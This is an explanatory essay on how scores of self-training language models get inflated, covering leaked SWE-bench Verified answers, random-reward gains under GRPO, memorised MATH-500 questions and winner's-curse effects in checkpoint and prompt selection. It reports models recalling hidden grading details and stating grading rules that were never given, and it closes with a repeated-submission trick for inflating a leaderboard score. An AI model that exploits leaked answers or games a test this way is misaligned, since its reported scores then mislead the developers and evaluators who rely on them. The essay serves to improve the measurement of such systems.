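OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. Its 500 tasks come from real bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. A model has to change the code so that it passes hidden checks. The bug reports and their fixes are public. The best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. But in February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting results on the test.

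One reason was faulty tasks. Engineers examined 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. Some hidden checks, for instance, require a specific function name that does not appear in the task. A model that solved every task except these 82 would score about 84%.

The other reason was contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the hidden checks required a parameter that the task didn't specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it had recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. Thirty-one tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the six-month rise in the best score, so leaks could have caused the rise, though this doesn't prove that they did. As scores approach 84%, knowing the original fixes becomes one of the few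 remaining ways to gain points.

OpenAI also had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. All three reproduced details of the original fixes or task descriptions for some tasks. OpenAI published selected examples but did not estimate how many points each model gained from leaks.

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder leaks. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) argues that every leaderboard should publish its audits, its leak checks and a second score on a cleaner subset of questions.

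Newer models show similar signs on other tests. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* ran two models on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0 and used an automatic judge to check whether they stated grading rules that the instructions hadn't given. Kimi K3.1 Pro did so on 9 tasks, and the earlier Kimi K3 on 1.

### What each defence misses

Developers usually begin by searching their training data for text that overlaps with the test. For *Rufus-Air* (2026), the developers sampled about 20 eight-word phrases from each test question and removed any training example that contained at least half of that question's sampled phrases. For the tests most prone to leaks, they checked every phrase, searched for passages with similar meanings and read the closest matches. The extra steps are worthwhile because matching text alone misses nearly all reworded questions. Spiesberger and colleagues tested several leading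 developers' published filters on known semantic duplicates, and none removed more than 6.5% of them. In a self-training loop, the developer also has to check the text the model generates in every cycle.

A canary is a unique random string that the publisher of a test puts in every file. Developers can remove any document containing it from their training data, and a model that can complete the string was evidently trained on the files. But the string is lost when somebody copies or rewords a question without including it, and it doesn't keep the test out of the training data unless developers filter for it.

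Outsiders who can't see the training data have to examine the model's behaviour. Many detectors check whether a model predicts the test questions suspiciously well. Wang and colleagues tried ten detectors on a deliberately contaminated model, and all of them became less accurate after reinforcement learning. Evaluators should therefore run such checks on the model before the loop begins. If a base model can continue a list of test questions, that is much stronger evidence of contamination, but failure doesn't prove that the questions were absent from its training data. ERNIE wrote out 96% of HumanEval but only 6% of HumanEval+, an extended version of the same test, probably because the two have different reference solutions and only exact matches counted. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gave Qwen models only the first part of each question, a probe that the next section describes.

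Rewriting the questions exposes word-for-word memorisation, as it did with the MATH copies, but it can also make them harder. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 68.0% on 89 modified software tasks, against 83.8% on the originals, and some of that drop may be because the modified tasks are harder. Comparing how much each score changes between checkpoints avoids this problem. Suppose the score on the original questions rises from 60% to 67% during self-training. If the score on the rewritten ones rises from 55% to 62%, the gain carries over to them. If it rises only from 55% to 56%, memorisation is the more likely explanation. Rewriting doesn't expose shallow generalisation, though, because a model that has practised one type of question will also do well on new versions. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points out that even questions generated from a template aren't guaranteed to be new, since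 a large body of training text may already contain them.

Questions written after the training data was collected can't have been copied directly into it. Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, regularly collect new articles, fiction and code and measure how well base models predict them. This method needs no answer key, but it measures text prediction rather than problem solving. They also warn that recently published text can still overlap with the training data, because new text can repeat old material.

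In a self-training loop, the relevant cutoff is the date of the newest data in the last cycle, which may be much later than the pretraining cutoff. New questions may also be easier or harder than the old ones, so a score on them means little unless the starting model is tested on them too.

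## Training with random or wrong rewards

A model's score can rise after reinforcement learning even if the model learned nothing from the rewards about which answers are right. Training also gives the model thousands of attempts in the expected answer format and can strengthen habits it already had. A random-reward control measures how much such effects contribute. The developer repeats the training run with the same model, questions and settings, but rewards answers at random. If the score rises as much as in the real run, the information in the real rewards didn't cause the gain.

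*Probe with Participation Trophies* includes a proof that coin-toss rewards carry no information about correctness, provided each toss is independent of the question, the answer and everything earlier in training. The proof does not apply if the developer uses gold labels to decide when to stop training or which checkpoint to keep.

### How rewards change the model

Most of the experiments below use an algorithm called GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization. The model writes a group of answers to each question, often 16, and each answer earns a reward of 1 or 0. GRPO then calculates each answer's advantage, which compares its reward with those of the whole group:

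A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If one answer in four earns a reward, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The rewarded answer then has an advantage of 1.73, and the others have −0.58 each. Training makes every word of the rewarded answer more likely and every word of the others less likely. If all the answers earn the same reward, the group has no effect on training.

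GRPO often makes several updates from one batch of answers, and a step called clipping limits how far they can go. Let ρ be a word's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. For each word, the training objective includes the term

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

where clip replaces any value outside the range with the nearest end of the range. With the common setting of ε = 0.2, a word in a rewarded answer gets no further push once its probability has risen by 20%. A word in an unrewarded answer gets no further push once its probability has fallen by 20%.

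Without clipping, the updates from random rewards should cancel out on average, because every answer is as likely to have a positive advantage as a negative one. This holds even for a good model, whose rewarded and unrewarded answers are both mostly correct. The earlier formula for random grading mistakes gives the same result. A coin toss grades half the answers wrongly, so the expected update is 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0 times the gold one.

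### Rewarding Qwen by coin toss

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found large gains anyway. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five kinds of reward and tested it on MATH-500, where it scored 49.4% before training. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

| Reward | Answers that earn it | After 150 steps | After 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold label | Correct answers | 28.8 | 29.1 |
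| Majority vote | Answers that match the starting model's most common one | 27.0 | 27.1 |
| Wrong label | Answers that match a wrong majority answer | 24.2 | 24.1 |
| Random | Half of all answers, by chance | 15.6 | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer in a box | 22.0 | 13.8 |

Majority voting raised the score by 27.1 points and random rewards raised it by 21.4, so the comparison supports crediting the votes with only 5.7 points, about a fifth of the gain. Somebody who ran only the majority-vote loop would have credited them with all 27.1. If each score came from one attempt per question, the standard error of the 5.7-point difference would be about 2.8 points, even before allowing for random variation between training runs. The difference also depends on when it is measured, because random rewards work more slowly. After 150 steps, majority voting was 11.4 points ahead of random rewards but only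 5.0 ahead of the format reward, which does not depend on correctness either.

The votes did carry information. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reports that at the start of TTRL, only 37% of the majority labels were right but 92% of the rewards were, because wrong answers rarely match a wrong majority label and so correctly earn no reward. The low starting score may also have enlarged every gain in the table. Chandak and colleagues listed this paper among those with doubtful baselines, and *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that one odd prompt raised the model's score by 19.4 points.

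The wrong labels were less misleading than they sound. Shao and colleagues kept only the training questions on which the model's majority answer was wrong, and rewarded that answer. They suggest that many of these answers came from largely correct reasoning. The model also had to state a readable answer to get any reward, so the training partly taught it how to format answers. Giving every wrong answer a reward of 1 and every right answer a reward of 0 is much more harmful. Wu, Zhang and colleagues did this with newly generated arithmetic problems in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), and the model's performance collapsed.

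The results also depended on the model. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse with random and wrong-label rewards. A gain from majority voting would therefore be better evidence that these models learned from their own outputs. But when Shao and colleagues tried TTRL, which uses majority voting, on ten models, it consistently helped the Qwen models and often had no effect on the others.

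Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the effect mostly disappeared on newer questions. On AIME 2024, training with gold labels raised the score by 15.3 points, and training with random rewards raised it by 10.2. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the training data of every model in the study, gold labels kept a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

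### Stronger habits

Shao and colleagues think that random rewards strengthen habits from pretraining, some of which happen to be useful. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B included Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it could not run the code. It wrote a program and then its predicted output. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without code. During training with random rewards, the share of answers with code rose gradually to as much as 95.6%.

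To test whether the code caused the improvement, the researchers made the untrained model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python." Its accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%, which fits the finding that random rewards don't help Llama. But the untrained model gained only 15 points this way, compared with 21.4 from random rewards, so writing more code is probably only part of the explanation.

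In another experiment, Shao and colleagues withheld rewards from answers that contained Python. The format reward then stopped helping, but wrong labels helped on MATH-500 as much as before. With gold labels, the model used more code at first and then less, as it got better at solving problems in words. This suggests that the gold labels taught it more than the habit of writing code.

Clipping could explain why random rewards favour what the model already tends to do. Suppose a word has a probability of 50%. If chance updates carry it above its upper limit of 60%, rewarded answers no longer push it up, while unrewarded ones still push it down, so it tends to drift back. Below the lower limit of 40%, the opposite happens, and the two effects balance. Wu and colleagues contrast this with a word at 85%. Its upper limit is 102%, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit has any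 effect, and it tends to keep the probability from falling. Over many updates, words that are already likely should become more likely.

When Shao and colleagues trained the model with clipping turned off, it did not improve reliably over 650 steps, whereas the run with clipping gained about 21 points. Repeated runs without clipping varied widely, and some improved by chance.

In an online note, Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared four algorithms on the 7B Qwen mathematics model. Under random rewards, RLOO and REBEL, which follow the true average gradient more closely than the other two, left accuracy flat. GRPO and PPO, an older algorithm that also uses clipping, changed accuracy considerably. GRPO raised it with one random seed and lowered it with another.

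They also tried a problem with no language model, a choice between two options with the same average reward. GRPO drifted towards whichever option was more likely at the start, while REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, did not. This is good evidence that GRPO is biased towards likely choices, but weaker evidence that the bias caused Qwen's gains, because a steady bias should have moved both seeds in the same direction.

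### Memorised answers

Wu and colleagues blame contamination. They gave models the beginning of a test question and let them continue. Qwen2.5-7B completed "For how many positive integers n > 1 is" with "2²⁴ a perfect nth power", exactly as in MATH-500, and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B generated a different question.

Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the questions word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8% and answered 2.4% correctly. On a May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, a newer test, Qwen completed none of the questions and answered 2% correctly. These results are hard to explain unless Qwen's training data included much of MATH-500.

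That doesn't yet prove that memorised answers caused the gains from random rewards. To test this, Wu and colleagues generated RandomCalculation, a set of arithmetic expressions with up to 20 steps that no model could have seen. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on 300 others. The answers often have long decimals, so the correct reward gave partial credit for coming close:

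reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

Here a is the model's answer and b is the right one. The full formula also adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. An answer of 200.5 when the right answer is 200 gets a reward of about 0.75. With these rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the starting model. Random rewards made training unstable. They produced slight gains at best on five-step problems, and those gains mostly disappeared on ten-step problems.

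RandomCalculation differs from MATH-500 in ways other than being new. Writing code without running it may help less with long decimals. Wu and colleagues note that on ten-step problems the model typically assigns its words a probability of about 50%, where clipping has little effect. So random rewards would probably fail here even if they worked by strengthening habits. The two explanations are also partly compatible, since Wu and colleagues think clipping brings out the memorised answers, which already have high probabilities.

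*Spurious Rewards Paradox* looked for memorised answers by measuring perplexity, which is high when a model gives a text a low probability. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on wrong labels, its perplexity fell on the correct MATH-500 answers but rose on the full text, which included the questions. For Llama, both rose. The researchers traced part of the effect in Qwen to layers 18 to 20, three of the stages in which the model processes text. When they restored some of the original weights in these layers, accuracy fell from 98% to 86% on a set of supposedly leaked MATH-500 questions but stayed at 70% on a set from LiveMathBench.

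The researchers treated questions as leaked if the model answered them wrongly before training and correctly afterwards. This partly assumes the conclusion, and some answers would have changed from wrong to right by chance. A more selective test weakened certain neurons only when a detector flagged a question as memorised. Of 128 MATH-500 questions that the model had newly got right, 19 became wrong again. This is direct evidence of memorisation for about 15% of the new correct answers, though the true share could be higher because the test only halved the activity of 50 neurons. The detector flagged no questions on LiveMathBench or AIME 2025.

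### Gains on other models and new problems

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute both explanations in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected only about 0.1% of words. They calculate that the unclipped part of the training signal is typically at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, and conclude that clipping can't provide a useful signal. The size ratio alone doesn't support this conclusion, because the unclipped part points in random directions and mostly cancels over many answers, while a steady bias adds up. If the ratio were 17 and the correction always pointed the same way, the accumulated totals would be about the same size after 290 answers (17²), far fewer than a training run produces.

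Their experiments are more convincing. Several Qwen runs without clipping improved under random rewards, and some runs with clipping got worse. So clipping doesn't seem necessary for a gain, although Shao and colleagues had found no reliable improvement without it.

Chen and colleagues also found gains in other models. Without clipping, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, but training broke down at around step 150. It made a similar gain with clipping. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may also be contaminated, did not improve, so contamination alone is not enough to produce the effect. The Llama result doesn't show that the effect can occur without contamination, because Chen and colleagues acknowledge signs of MATH-500 contamination in both its base model and its teacher model.

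They propose that stronger models benefit more because random rewards do them less damage. If n of 16 answers are correct, the expected damage is n(16 − n)/16, which is 4 with 8 correct answers and 1.75 with 14. But by their definitions, the useful push from gold labels is also n(16 − n)/16, so random rewards cancel all of it on average, for strong and weak models alike. The formula may explain why strong models' scores fluctuate less during training, but it doesn't explain why those scores rise.

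*Probe with Participation Trophies* provides the best evidence of gains without leaked questions. The researchers generated new arithmetic problems and used them to train checkpoints of OLMo-2, a model whose training data is public. At the end of the main pretraining stage, the model gained an average of 79.5 points with gold labels and 4.3 with random rewards. After a little further pretraining on selected high-quality text, the average gain with random rewards was 26.8 points, from a starting score of 13.5%. Most of this gain came from four of the eight runs, which ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. Across twelve checkpoints from this later stage, the average change with random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points, and only three gained more than 10.

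The researchers then replaced the questions with random words but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and put the answer on a marked line. A later OLMo-2 checkpoint still rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, every score stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The prompts contained no problems to solve, so the gains probably came from better use of abilities the model already had, perhaps including better formatting.

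Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Mirage or Method?*, which tests several surprising claims about reinforcement learning, including that rewards need not be very accurate. Many of the surprising results appeared only when the starting model already had a high pass@k on the task, while ordinary reinforcement learning also worked on harder tasks. In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues say that gains from random rewards need not reflect real improvements in capability.

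In October 2026, Gupta and Joshi still considered the cause an open question, and the competing explanations were clipping, contamination and model strength. There may well be more than one cause. Memorised answers probably contribute to Qwen's gains on MATH-500, but they can't explain OLMo-2's gains on newly generated problems.

### When a random-reward run is a fair control

Comparing the real run with a random-reward run is easiest to interpret when random rewards leave the model's accuracy about where it started. A gain in the real run then probably came from the information in its rewards. When random rewards change the score a lot, subtracting that change from the real run's gain can mislead. Suppose training with majority voting raises a score by 2 points and training with random rewards lowers it by 6. The 8-point difference shows that the votes were better than random rewards, but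 the model improved by only 2 points. Comparing the trained model with a frozen control, which is the starting model put through the same evaluations, shows this smaller gain.

Subtracting the random-reward gain can also underestimate the effect of the real rewards. If writing code raises the score by 15 points, the real rewards might have taught the model to write code even without the side effects of training. The subtraction would then remove some points that the real rewards had produced.

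Equal gains in the two runs also don't prove that the content of the model's outputs was irrelevant. Both runs train on the model's own answers, and the random-reward run may improve because those answers contain useful habits. In another experiment from *Probe with Participation Trophies*, an OLMo-2 checkpoint given random rewards gained an average of 13.7 points when trained on its own saved answers and 4.5 when trained on those of an earlier checkpoint. The runs varied widely, but the text of the answers probably mattered even though the rewards contained no information. A random-reward control tests only whether it mattered which answers earned rewards.

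The control should also reward answers as often as the real run does. Training on majority votes stops changing the model once all 16 answers in a group agree, but training on random rewards keeps changing it because 16 coin tosses almost never come out the same. A developer can avoid this mismatch by calculating majority-vote rewards for the control's own answers and then shuffling them within each group.

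A single control run is not enough. In the OLMo-2 experiment where four of eight runs made large gains, a developer with one run could easily have concluded that random rewards do nothing. With results this variable, even the average of three runs would have a standard error of roughly 17 points. Gupta and Joshi recommend adding a format-reward run, training more than one family of models, and using tests newer than the model. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen.

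Some loops, such as STaR, filter the model's answers and fine-tune on those that pass. The equivalent control fine-tunes on the same number of answers, picked at random. This control can also raise scores, as Qwen3-30B-Instruct improved without any filter. A developer who added a correctness filter to that loop could credit it with part of the gain only if the filtered loop scored higher than the unfiltered one.

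## Selecting the best checkpoint, run or question

A training project produces a score for every checkpoint, run and test, and researchers choose which ones to report. The best score usually overstates the model's true performance, an effect called the winner's curse. It also tends to rise when there are more rounds to choose from, so selection can make an unchanged model appear to improve.

### How an unchanged model appears to improve

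Suppose a model's true accuracy stays at 60% and a developer tests it on 200 new questions in each round. Each score has a standard error of 3.5 points, and the highest of eight independent scores is, on average, 1.42 standard errors above the true value. If the developer plots the best score so far, the line can never go down, and by the eighth round it will reach about 64.9% on average.

Using the same 200 questions in every round makes the effect smaller, because only the model's sampled answers vary between rounds. If the model always solves 100 of the questions, never solves 60, and solves each of the other 40 half the time, its scores vary between rounds with a standard deviation of only 1.6 points.

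| Rounds so far | Expected best score, new questions each round | Expected best score, same questions each round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 62.0% | 60.9% |
| 4 | 63.6% | 61.6% |
| 8 | 64.9% | 62.3% |

The effect is much larger if the developer counts a question as solved once any round has solved it. With a constant solve rate of 50% on every question, the share of questions ever solved is 50% after one round, 75% after two and 87.5% after three. This share is pass@k, where k increases by one each round.

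Retesting only the failed questions also produces a false gain. In the mixed set of 200 questions, the model typically fails 80 in the first round: the 60 it never solves and 20 of the 40 it solves half the time. On a second attempt at those 80, it gets about 10 right. If the developer adds these to the 120 it solved before, the score rises from 60% to 65%. The model would also have failed about 10 of the 120 on a second attempt, but the developer didn't retest them. The false gain is due to regression to the mean, and asking every question in every round prevents it.

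### A loop that keeps whatever scores better

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured how much selection distorts the results of a real loop. The loop changes a model's instructions, not its weights, but a developer who keeps a new checkpoint only if it beats the old one makes the same kind of choice.

The loop starts with a one-sentence instruction such as "Classify the question." In each of 20 generations, a Qwen model receives its current instruction and four of its mistakes, then writes four new versions of the instruction. A program scores each version on a selection set of 16, 64 or 256 questions, fixed throughout the run. Under the simplest rule, greedy acceptance, the best new version replaces the current one if it scores higher. The tasks are TREC (sorting questions into 50 types), Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types)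 and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). Hu and Tang also measure accuracy on 600 questions that are not used for selection.

Greedy acceptance keeps a change only if it raises the score on the selection set, so that score cannot fall. An unchanged model's scores would rise through four ordinary rounds only about 4% of the time, but under greedy acceptance a climb without setbacks results from the procedure and is not evidence of learning.

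The table compares the gain on the selection set with the true gain, which Hu and Tang estimated from held-out questions. It averages over all their acceptance rules and several models. The typical error is the root-mean-square error, which counts both overestimates and underestimates.

| Points | 16 selection questions | 64 selection questions | 256 selection questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average true gain | 6.2 | 9.6 | 14.2 |
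| Average overstatement on the selection set | 10.8 | 6.1 | 1.8 |
| Typical error on the selection set | 15.5 | 9.0 | 4.7 |
| Typical error on 64 separate audit questions | 5.7 | 6.3 | 6.7 |

With 16 questions, the average gain on the selection set was 17.0 points, but the true gain was 6.2. The mix of rules differs between columns, so the first row doesn't isolate the benefit of a larger selection set. On Banking77, greedy loops with 16 questions raised the selection score by 12.5 points, while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

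The gap between selection and held-out scores persisted with a newer model and a better starting instruction. When Qwen3.5-4B began with a competent instruction, the first four runs with 16 selection questions had average gains on those questions of 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77, while held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points. Hu and Tang found the same pattern in GEPA, a program that automatically improves prompts. When GEPA started from its own best prompts and used 16 validation questions, validation accuracy rose by 25.0 points on both tasks, but held-out accuracy rose by 1.6 and 4.1. This doesn't undermine GEPA's published gains, which come from separate test sets.

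### Where the overstatement comes from

Hu and Tang explain the size of the effect with a simple statistical model. The new versions of the instruction differ in true accuracy, with standard deviation s, and each score also contains its own random error, with standard deviation e. If the selection questions are fresh, the measured gain of the best-scoring version exceeds its true gain by an average of

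κ × e² / √(s² + e²)

Here κ is the average value of the largest of several draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.03 for four draws. If s is 4 points and e is 8 points with 16 selection questions, the overstatement is 7.4 points. With 256 questions, e falls to 2 points and the overstatement falls to 0.9 points.

Accepting only apparent improvements makes matters worse, because most new versions are harmful. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of them, depending on the model and task, beat the instruction they were meant to replace. If a version lowers accuracy by 5 points and the random error has a standard deviation of 5 points, that version will still score higher than the current instruction about one time in six. In those cases, it will appear to raise accuracy by an average of 2.6 points.

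The calculation was close to the average results for changes accepted in the first generation, when the selection questions were still fresh. It predicted overstatements of 9.0, 3.8 and 1.3 points for the three set sizes, and Hu and Tang observed 9.1, 3.2 and 0.1. Its predictions for individual tasks were off by several points.

A small separate audit corrects the average bias. The developer sets aside 64 questions, never uses them to choose anything, and scores only the starting and current instructions on them. This takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of what the loop uses with 16 selection questions. For a single run, the audit is still typically wrong by about 6 points, roughly the size of the average true gain in those loops. It is also less precise than a selection set of 256 questions, even though that set is biased. Hu and Tang estimate that detecting gains of a few points requires a few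 hundred audit questions. The audit is no longer separate from selection if the developer looks at the result and then chooses a different instruction.

### Stricter acceptance rules

One remedy is to require stronger evidence before accepting a change. Hu and Tang tried a rule that uses an exact paired test at the 5% level, like the coin-toss calculation for questions that switch between right and wrong. With 16 questions, a new version needs a net gain of at least five correct answers, or 31 points, to pass. In eight runs with a small model on TREC, this rule accepted 2 changes in total, compared with 22 under greedy acceptance, and the average held-out gain was 6.3 points rather than 13.7.

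Another rule, select-then-confirm, picks the best version on half of the selection set and accepts it only if it also beats the current instruction on the other half. A third uses results from a pilot run to estimate how good the proposals usually are. In its simplest form, where the errors are independent, it accepts a change only if the measured gain exceeds

−μ × e² / s²

where μ is the average true effect of a proposal. If the average proposal lowers accuracy by 2 points, with s at 4 and e at 8, the measured gain has to exceed 8 points.

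Neither rule beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. With 16 questions, select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points lower and the pilot-based rule 2.1 points lower, though chance could explain both differences. Enlarging the selection set from 16 to 256 questions helped more on TREC, raising the small model's held-out gain under greedy acceptance from 13.7 to 24.2 points. It made no clear difference on GSM8K.

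Stricter rules can still make the final score less misleading. In the TREC runs with 16 questions, the final selection score exceeded held-out accuracy by 17.3 points under greedy acceptance and by 5.9 points under the paired test. The best rule may therefore depend on whether a developer wants the best model or an accurate measurement, but both goals require held-out questions.

The stricter rules may help so little partly because of an effect that Hu and Tang call lock-in. Suppose the current instruction has a true accuracy of 60% but got 12 of the 16 selection questions (75%) right by luck. A new version with a true accuracy of 68% will get about 11 right on average, so it will usually fail to beat the lucky score and the loop will reject it.

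The results fit this explanation. When a new version replaced an instruction the loop had already selected, its gain was overstated by 5.2 points with 16 questions, about half the 9.7-point overstatement expected on fresh questions. But Hu and Tang did not isolate lock-in as the cause. In the one setting where they drew new selection questions every generation, the final gain was no higher, though that comparison used only three runs. A score may still stop rising because the model has run out of useful changes.

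### When a lucky baseline hides an improvement

Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, make use of the same effect. A developer trains several candidate models, keeps the one that scores best on a set of questions, trains it further, and then has to decide whether the update is an improvement. The chosen model probably had some luck on those questions, so an update that doesn't share that luck looks worse by comparison. For example, if the chosen model scored 62% with a true accuracy of 60%, an update that raises the true accuracy to 61% may well look like a decline.

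In experiments with Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B, the chosen model's score on 256 selection questions was 1.3 to 3.3 points higher than on an independent test. Only part of this difference remained after the update, so measuring the gain from the update on the same selection questions understated it by about 1.1 to 1.8 points on average.

This is consistent with the overstated gains in Hu and Tang's loops, which started with an instruction that nobody had selected for its score and ended with one that the loop had selected for its score. Selecting the later model by its score inflates the gain, whereas selecting the baseline that way tends to shrink it. If a developer chooses the best of several starting checkpoints and the next cycle scores even higher on the same questions, the choice of baseline is unlikely to explain the rise.

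Chen and Li prove that, under certain conditions, reusing the selection questions in an exact paired test keeps the chance of accepting a useless or harmful update at or below 5%. Reuse also saves computation because the chosen model's answers already exist, so 256 new evaluations provide 256 comparisons instead of 128.

The tests included useful updates and updates designed to do harm. On Banking77, the method accepted 22 of 24 useful updates and none of the 24 harmful ones. A test on new questions with the same budget accepted 21 of the useful updates and none of the harmful ones. On a task about word forms, the method accepted 26 of 32 useful updates and the test on new questions accepted 28. Neither approach led to clearly higher accuracy.

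The guarantee covers only one update, and it requires the developer to fix the training data, settings and random seed for each candidate's update before seeing the selection scores. Most self-training loops run several cycles, which breaks these conditions. A developer who studies the failed questions before designing the next cycle also breaks them, and the updated model's score may then still be inflated by luck, possibly more than before.

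### Choosing among checkpoints and runs

In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) measured the benefit of picking the best checkpoint in 75 fine-tuning runs. Each run had between 10 and 31 checkpoints, and the best and worst typically differed by 3.5 points. They repeatedly split the test questions in half, picked the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on one half, and compared it with the final checkpoint. The chosen checkpoint was 1.33 points better on the half used to choose it but only 0.05 points better on the other half, so nearly all of the apparent benefit was luck.

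Choosing checkpoints with separate validation questions did not help much either. In 60 of the mathematics runs, checkpoints chosen on about 300 validation questions scored only 0.01 points higher on the test than the final checkpoints, with a 95% interval from −0.33 to +0.35. Using the full validation set instead of 32 questions raised test accuracy by 0.32 points, just enough to match keeping the last checkpoint.

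*Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2025) compared rules for selecting checkpoints when training three small models with reinforcement learning. After training on GSM8K, the checkpoints with the best validation rewards scored 0.3 to 0.7 points higher on MATH-500 than the final checkpoints. On a harder mathematics test, they scored lower than the final checkpoints for two of the three models. With only three runs per model, these results are not good evidence that selecting by validation reward helps.

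Choosing a checkpoint matters more when accuracy really changes during training. The SRT run that ended up answering 1 to every problem had much better checkpoints earlier, so its last checkpoint was clearly the wrong choice. But the best checkpoint's accuracy still has to be measured on questions that weren't used to select it.

Some developers choose a different checkpoint for each test, so no single model may have achieved all the scores they report. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) found that, across 24 reinforcement learning experiments, this raised the average score by 0.52 points compared with using the single checkpoint that had the best average. Compared with stopping every run at the same number of steps, it added 1.98 points for the baseline methods and 1.71 for the new ones. Some of that difference may be real, since the checkpoint at the fixed number of steps may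 actually be worse. The choice of checkpoint can also determine which method ranks higher when scores are close. On mathematics with OLMo-3-7B, one new method beat another by 23.3% to 22.2% at their best checkpoints, but both scored 21.2% at a fixed number of steps.

*PragReST* (2026), which trains a model on self-generated questions about implied meaning, selects its checkpoint in a better way. The developers generated a new set of questions, removed any that appeared in the training data, and picked the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on the rest. This set shared no questions with the four test benchmarks, so the test scores did not influence the choice. However, the judge that provided the training rewards also scored this set, which may favour checkpoints that suit that judge.

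Picking the best of several training runs can also mislead, because the chosen model may really be better than the others without the training method being better. Suppose the true accuracy of a method's runs has a standard deviation of 4.4 points, about the spread in the Greek reasoning experiment. The best of three runs will then be about 3.7 points more accurate than the average run. Anyone who uses that model gets the full benefit, but a control method would gain as much from three runs. A fair comparison uses the average of all runs from each method, or the best of an equal number from each.

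The same applies to statistical tests. If a developer runs five independent tests on an unchanged model, and each has a 5% chance of showing a significant gain, the chance that at least one does is about 23%.

### Correcting a score after selection

Two methods from 2026 try to correct for selection after it has happened. One, from *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026), was designed for leaderboards. It repeatedly draws a random sample of the test's tasks, ranks all the models on that sample, and measures how far the winner's score exceeds its score on the full test. The average excess, scaled to account for the smaller sample, estimates how much luck adds to the first-place score. The method works even when the models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, as checkpoints from one run do.

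On a SWE-bench Verified leaderboard with 173 entries, the two leaders each solved 79.2% of the 500 tasks. The method estimated that this score was 0.9 points too high, which gives a corrected score of 78.3%. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Those 7 rises may still reflect real improvement, because the previous leader's score was probably inflated too. To check the method on 14 benchmarks, the researchers ranked the models on half of the tasks and rescored them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 to 0.73 points. The method can't correct for leaked answers or faulty tasks, which were more serious problems for SWE-bench Verified.

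*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes SIREN, a method for evaluating prompts and programs that a developer has tuned on a benchmark. The developer first freezes a shortlist of candidates and collects a separate pool of questions. SIREN splits the pool many times, each time using one part to set each candidate's weight and the other to measure the weighted average score. The final estimate is the average over the splits. SIREN also calculates the estimate's uncertainty, including the uncertainty about which candidate is best.

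SIREN estimates how well the selection procedure works on average, which can differ from the accuracy of the candidate the developer uses. In the main experiments, its weights depend only weakly on the candidates' scores. If two candidates score 60% and 70%, they get weights of about 47.5% and 52.5%, so the estimate is close to a plain average. A developer who intends to use only the top candidate would need a setting that gives that candidate nearly all the weight.

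### Using one test again and again

Selection can inflate a score more when each new attempt builds on the results of earlier ones. Suppose a test has 500 yes-or-no questions, and somebody who knows none of the answers submits 100 sets of random guesses and learns only the total score of each set. The best of the 100 will score about 56%. But the guesser can also reverse every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, then combine all 100 sets by taking the majority answer to each question. The combined set will score about 64% on this test and 50% on any new one.

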